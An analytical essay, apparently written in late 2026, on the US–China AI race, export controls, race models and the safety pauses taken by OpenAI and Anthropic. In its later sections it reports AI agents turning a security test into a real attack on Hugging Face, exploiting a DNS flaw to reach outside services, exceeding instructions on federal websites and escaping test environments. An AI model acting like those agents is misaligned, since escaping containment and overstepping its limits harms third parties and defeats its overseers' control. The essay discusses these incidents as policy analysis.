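Stricter controls give America a larger advantage in every column of the table. The usual objection, which Jensen Huang made while he ran Nvidia, is that strict controls push China to build its own chip industry sooner. Nvidia would gain from selling more chips to China, but the objection still matters. If strict controls caused Chinese production to succeed and loose ones caused it to stay weak, America would have five times as much compute as China in 2030 under either policy. Strict controls would still have given America a larger advantage for several years before then.

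### What the compute gap has done to the lag

A tenfold compute gap ought to make Chinese developers fall further behind each year. By Greenblatt's formula, a developer with equally good staff and a tenth of the R&D compute would progress about 35% as fast. If the frontier rises by 14 points a year, that developer would gain about 5 and fall another 9 behind.

Moonshot's best score rose from 140.6 in July 2025 to 151.6 in April 2026, or about 14 points a year, the same rate as the frontier. This estimate is rough, and one company's best models are a selective sample. Still, a start-up with far fewer chips kept pace with the world's richest laboratories, most likely because it could cheaply copy what they had already worked out.

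Export controls have not stopped Chinese developers from following the leaders, but they may partly explain why none has led. The developers' lag was longest in 2023 and early 2024, soon after the controls began, and has been shorter since. The shorter lag does not show that the controls failed, because it might have shrunk further without them.

### The "no moat" argument

In 2023 someone leaked an internal Google memo whose author thought that AI laboratories had "no moat". As Woodward and Rogoyski summarise it, nothing fundamental stopped one laboratory from overtaking another. People who make this argument today usually rely on three premises:

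1. Rivals soon learn what the leader knows.
2. They can then match its results at a fraction of the cost.
3. Customers won't pay much more for a model that is only slightly better.

The first premise is roughly right for developers that already have skilled staff and plenty of chips. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have repeatedly caught up with each other within months. But knowledge does not spread by itself. Meta had money, chips and access to the same papers, and still fell 20 months behind.

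There is good evidence for the second premise, but the leading models keep improving. By the time Kimi K2.5 matched Grok 4 so cheaply, the best American model was about six points ahead of both. At each new level, a follower also has to pay for experiments and failed runs, not only for the final training run. Running a free model costs money too. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, so at one byte each it needs 2.8 terabytes of memory just to load, which would fill about ten of Nvidia's B300 chips.

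Sales contradict the third premise. OpenAI and Anthropic together had a revenue run rate of $105 billion in August 2026, although anyone could download a model roughly half a year behind theirs. Some customers pay for reliability or support, or do not trust a Chinese model with their data, so better scores do not explain all of the revenue. Competition still limits what the leaders can charge, as OpenAI's steep price cuts that summer showed.

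The memo's conclusion has held up well among the American leaders, none of which has been able to keep the others from overtaking it. But no open-weight or Chinese model has taken the overall lead on Epoch AI's index since 2023. The leaders as a group do seem to have a moat, probably consisting more of chips, money and experienced staff than of secrets.

### What a few months are worth

A lead can pay for itself even if rivals catch up in six months. Anthropic had $17 billion in sales in the third quarter of 2026, or $34 billion over two quarters at that rate. Its entire compute bill for the first half of the year was $8.9 billion. Anthropic would have made some of the $34 billion without a better model, but the lead would be worth its cost even if it produced only a fairly small share of those sales.

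A lead of a few months can also matter for security. In April 2026, Anthropic's partners were using Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws in their software. Three months later, the strongest open-weight model could not complete any of the 41 exploits in the government test. Defenders who get the better model first can fix many of the flaws that attackers would later find with a free one.

The value of a lead depends heavily on how fast the frontier is moving. At 14 points a year, a six-month lead is 7 points. If AI research doubled the pace for everyone, a six-month lead would be 14 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and the best models of August 2026.

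Rhodium Group sees the main disagreement over American policy as whether AI that builds its own successors will give whoever gets there first a decisive lead, or whether its effects will arrive gradually. Anthropic takes the first view and urges America not to make it easier for the Chinese government to catch up. The company would benefit commercially if its Chinese competitors had fewer chips, but that does not make its argument wrong.

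Parrack thinks the American advantage in compute matters more than a research lead of a few months. Once AI systems can do research themselves, a country with nine times the compute can run many more AI researchers and more experiments. It can also put more AI workers into the rest of the economy. On this view, a Chinese developer that matched the best American model tomorrow would still be at a serious disadvantage, because it could run far fewer copies.

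### Whether a follower can pass the leader by imitation

A developer that only copies the leader can never lead. If it reproduces everything the leader does six months later, its best model is always as good as the leader's was six months ago. A shorter delay narrows the gap but doesn't put the copier ahead. To get ahead, it has to add something the leader lacks, or the leader has to slow down.

Imitation can still be a good start. A follower that learns cheaply which methods work can spend more of its budget on new ones, and it can learn from several leaders with different strengths. Anthropic seems to have adopted large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning later than OpenAI, but it overtook OpenAI in 2026. By then it had better coding models, an advantage it had not copied from OpenAI, and probably about as much research compute as OpenAI.

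A distilled model can match or surpass the model it learned from. On tasks that a program can mark, such as mathematics and coding, the follower can start from the stronger model's answers and then improve by trial and error. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored higher than GPT-6 Astra on one index, which suggests that a follower can pass particular American models, whether or not Moonshot used distillation.

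Chinese developers would find the last step hardest. Copying saves them most of the experiments their rivals have already done, but nobody has yet done the experiments needed at the frontier. There they would have to compete using about a tenth of their rivals' compute.

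## Pauses and release limits as factors in the race

A follower can also catch up when the leader slows down. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each halted or postponed some of their most advanced work for safety reasons, and governments gained or sought powers to hold models back. The leading developers are often only weeks apart, so even a short pause could change their order.

### A model of the choice between speed and safety

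*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise succeeds.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team with e = 0 doesn't mind who succeeds, while a team with e = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

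Suppose two teams have capabilities of 0.8 and 0.6, both know this, and e is 0.5. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.6, its score would be 0.2. The rival could beat that with a safety level just under 0.4, which would give it almost a 40% chance of success. Letting the leader win would be worth only 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 to the rival, so the rival would choose the lower safety level and overtake the leader.

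If the leader chose a safety level of 0.4 instead, its score would be 0.4. To win, the rival would have to cut its own safety to just under 0.2, which would make winning worth just under 0.2 to it. Letting the leader win would be worth 0.2 (0.4 × 0.5), so the rival would no longer gain by overtaking. The leader could then stay at 0.4 and win, with a 60% chance of disaster.

When everyone's capability is known, the leader's safety level is its lead in capability divided by the enmity, e, up to a maximum of 1. Either doubling the lead in the example to 0.4 or halving the enmity would reduce the chance of disaster to 20%. With a lead of only 0.05, it would be 90%.

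Armstrong and colleagues also found that knowing more about capabilities can make the race more dangerous. The table applies their formulas to teams with e = 1 whose capabilities are equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 2.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No one's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
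| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Two teams that know nothing about their positions in the race would gain too little from cutting safety to justify the risk, but a team that knows a rival is close behind has a strong reason to cut it.

### How well the model fits today's developers

Today's leaders are close together and can see each other's scores on public rankings, which resembles the most dangerous row of the table. But they can't see each other's unreleased models, so their situation is somewhere between the last two rows.

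Safety measures slow AI development. 刘 (2026) reported in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* that OpenAI estimates monitoring adds about 20% to the compute of the inference it monitors. If all of OpenAI's R&D compute carried that overhead, the same chips would do 17% less research. By Greenblatt's formula, progress would be about 8% slower.

But carelessness can also slow developers down, which the model leaves out. In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, *ai arms race*, one reader argued that developers need some safety for their systems to work in the real world, and suggested adding a government regulator to the model. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 support the first point, because they resulted directly from security failures.

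The model assumes a single finish line, which fits the competition between AI developers badly. Developers have repeatedly overtaken one another, and OpenAI still took in $10 billion in a quarter when Anthropic had higher revenue. The assumption would fit better if automating AI R&D eventually gave one developer a permanent lead. The model also assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster, but a developer in second place can lose control of an AI system during testing.

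### OpenAI's pauses in August and September

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons for the company's August 2026 slowdown. In July, an OpenAI security test turned into a real cyberattack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Soon afterwards, OpenAI saw early evidence that its unreleased model Astra might reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability in the company's safety rules.

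OpenAI began on 8 August by pausing some internal work on Astra and delaying its wider release, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026). On 18 August OpenAI disclosed that it had also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it meant to release. Some of that training had resumed by then, but its largest planned run was still on hold. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, still expected new models soon and said the pause would affect later ones.

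OpenAI regained the lead on Epoch AI's index with GPT-6 Astra, which was on sale by 11 September. The August pause didn't prevent this, probably because most of the work on Astra was already done.

OpenAI then decided not to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). It also paused training of its latest models for 11 days, until 1 October. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) explains that experimental models had used a flaw in DNS, the internet's address system, to reach outside services. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that OpenAI announced the pause hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites.

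The two training pauses lasted 25 days in total. Even if all progress had stopped, OpenAI would have lost only about one point on Epoch AI's index at the usual 14 points a year, or two points at double that pace. The withheld release may have hurt OpenAI more. The company had no new Astra model to sell until mid-November, and its revenue run rate was flat for much of that time, though other causes, including competition from Claude Opus 5.5, could explain this.

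OpenAI expects to pause again as new problems emerge. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. Such a rule would make some delays routine.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a slowdown. He gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026): AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a badly aligned group of agents could do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over the entire internet.

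On 30 November Amodei announced in a second essay that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as intended. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

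Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the American leaders are rarely more than a few months apart. Progress on Epoch AI's index runs at 14 points a year, so six weeks is worth 1.6 points, slightly less than the usual margin by which a new model takes the lead. If the delay pushed Anthropic's next model back by the full six weeks, it could easily determine which company led that spring.

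Anthropic has paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. The pause hurts its sales more than its research, since its own staff can still use the models. The pause also keeps rivals from using the models in their own research.

As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it to improve future models. This delay slows its research.

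### Why six weeks becomes two or three days

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks this is slightly too low. The estimate is small because the rest of Anthropic's research continues during the delay. Its staff can keep testing ideas and improving existing models, and the delayed run can use what they learn in the meantime.

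Delaying a model slows research only by the difference between that model and the next best one available. To take a hypothetical figure, if the next model would make research 6% faster than the current one does, getting it 42 days late would set research back by about two and a half days.

Waiting periods have a larger effect because they apply to each successive model. The AI Futures Project modelled what would happen if developers adopted them throughout the period when AI takes over AI research.

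| Wait before using a new model for AI research | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | about 2 months | about 3.5–5 months |

In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) calculated that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days. The 126-day and 37-day delays are medians of very wide ranges. The 60-day wait is Amodei's proposal for legislation, and their estimate for it is generous because they assumed it would apply to every small improvement in an AI model. They used the AI Futures Project's own model, so their result is not independent confirmation.

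Other changes could slow Anthropic more than the delayed run. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post noted that the company was also moving many researchers from capabilities to safety. If it moved a tenth of its research labour to safety, Greenblatt's formula implies that progress would be almost 6% slower, a loss of about 20 days over a year.

### Whether a leader can afford to spend its lead

A leading developer can spend some of its lead on safety and remain ahead. With a four-month lead, it could spend six weeks on safety and still be two and a half months ahead. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, at maximum enmity, the highest safety level a leader can adopt without losing first place equals its lead. Amodei claims that Anthropic has already made this trade-off several times. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as saying that the company has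 given up revenue and "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. Mowshowitz agrees that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage, but adds that at other times it doesn't.

This argument works only if the lead is large enough. Judging by released models, Anthropic had no lead over OpenAI in early December 2026, and its lead over Chinese developers was perhaps six months. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, but Anthropic did not have that long a lead over either. Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years, and concludes that the United States would probably need an agreement with China.

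The usual objection to a unilateral pause is that a rival will take the lead. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026) quotes a remark, apparently from Anthropic, that such a pause "would change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider discussion that is missing. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post gave the example of a developer that thinks AI has an 80% chance of going well if that developer leads and a 60% chance if another does. To that developer, stopping alone would look like a bad choice.

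Every developer can use this reasoning. If each believes it is 20 percentage points safer than the others, nobody slows down, although at most one of them can be right. The example also treats stopping completely as the only alternative to racing. A pause of a few weeks helps a rival much less than a complete stop would, especially when the rival has just paused as well.

A leader may also not know how much time it can spare, as Fable 5.2's short-lived "four-month" lead showed. Better information about rivals' capabilities would help a cautious leader avoid slowing down on the basis of a lead it didn't have, though in the model it would also tempt close rivals to cut corners. Outside inspectors could partly avoid this problem by checking each company's safety practices without telling its rivals how capable its models are.

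### Whose interest a slowdown serves

Developers can also have selfish reasons to slow down or to ask others to. Siegler (2026) lists the cynical explanations in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*: the leaders want to keep newcomers out, cut their spending, or hide a shortage of compute. OpenAI was in fact short of compute that September. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that the company had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan.

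刘 reports another suspicion, that "paused for safety" could become the standard excuse for a training run that went badly. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent those six weeks on later training anyway, which outsiders can't easily check. Another commenter replied that a fake pause would be risky after such a public promise, because an employee might expose it.

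Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that Amodei's moral concerns and his financial interests can't be aligned. Karpf points out that Amodei was worried enough to call for a slowdown but not enough to delay Anthropic's stock-market listing. Amodei's September essay also promised that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice "commercial advantage". A company near the front would have reason to favor an agreement that preserved each developer's position.

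A pause that loses a company sales or research time is much better evidence of sincerity than endorsing an essay, which requires no sacrifice. Goertzel (2026) reports in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"* that Altman and Elon Musk quickly endorsed Amodei's essay and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind did so more cautiously. Self-interest doesn't obviously explain support from companies further behind, since a freeze would have hurt Musk's xAI, which had been about five months behind in August, though a developer that is behind might hope that only the leaders would slow down.

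### Slowing down together

If every developer slowed down by the same amount, none would lose its place. Amodei proposes three steps towards such a slowdown. First, outside evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee, which Anthropic has committed to allow. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, their governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

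In September, Altman talked with OpenAI's staff about a coordinated voluntary pause. Competition law makes such agreements difficult because it generally forbids rivals from agreeing to restrict what they produce. Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination would need government support. He cites bank inspectors as a precedent for the evaluators, but Karpf objects that bank inspectors are effective only because regulators can impose serious penalties.

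The details of a joint rule would affect who leads. Anthropic's 14-day wait applies only to models that advance the frontier. If every developer adopted it, a follower whose new model only matched the leader's would not have to wait, so leads would tend to shrink. A common ceiling on R&D compute would remove much of the richest developers' advantage and make talent more important, while cutting everyone's compute by the same percentage would preserve that advantage.

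Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI has suggested common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A developer already at the limit would have to stop improving its pretraining while the others caught up, and competition would move to reinforcement learning. Such a limit would be easy to cheat. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that a developer could build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. The model would give almost no probability to any word containing a Z, so its perplexity score would be very poor. They support perplexity limits as part of a larger agreement but prefer other methods of slowing down.

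An agreement among American companies would still let Chinese developers catch up. The AI Futures Project favors pausing AI research as soon as possible and trying hard to negotiate a slowdown with China. If negotiations failed, it would have America resume research as slowly as it could without losing its lead. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September to share information on AI dangers, but Trump said afterwards that America would not be "putting on brakes" because it was leading China by a lot.

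### Testing before release and European enforcement

In August 2026 the White House was planning to vet frontier models before their wide release, and other AI leaders had endorsed Hassabis's proposal for an industry body to test them. A four-week wait for approval would leave the developers' order unchanged if it applied to all of them, but if the leader's review took four weeks longer than its rival's, it would lose more than half of a typical seven-week lead. The speed and consistency of the reviews could therefore affect the ranking as much as the standard that models have to meet.

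A review that covered only public releases would let developers keep using new models for their own research. It would also make Chinese models look closer to American ones, since an American agency couldn't delay a model that a Chinese company released at home. With a one-month review, a six-month gap between released models would shrink to about five months. Amodei wants the government to be able to block training and internal use as well, which could slow a developer's research directly.

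The European Commission already has some of these powers. According to The Next Web, since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their makers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to formally investigate Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, because both had disclosed that their agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems.

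A fine alone would hardly affect the race. At third-quarter sales rates, a fine of 3% of annual revenue would be about $2 billion for Anthropic and $1.2 billion for OpenAI, and both have more than $100 billion. Losing access to European customers would be much worse, and Google or Meta could win those customers if the Commission restricted only the two companies it was investigating. But some lawyers argue that the law exempts research. If they are right, the Commission might have little power over the internal testing that caused the incidents.
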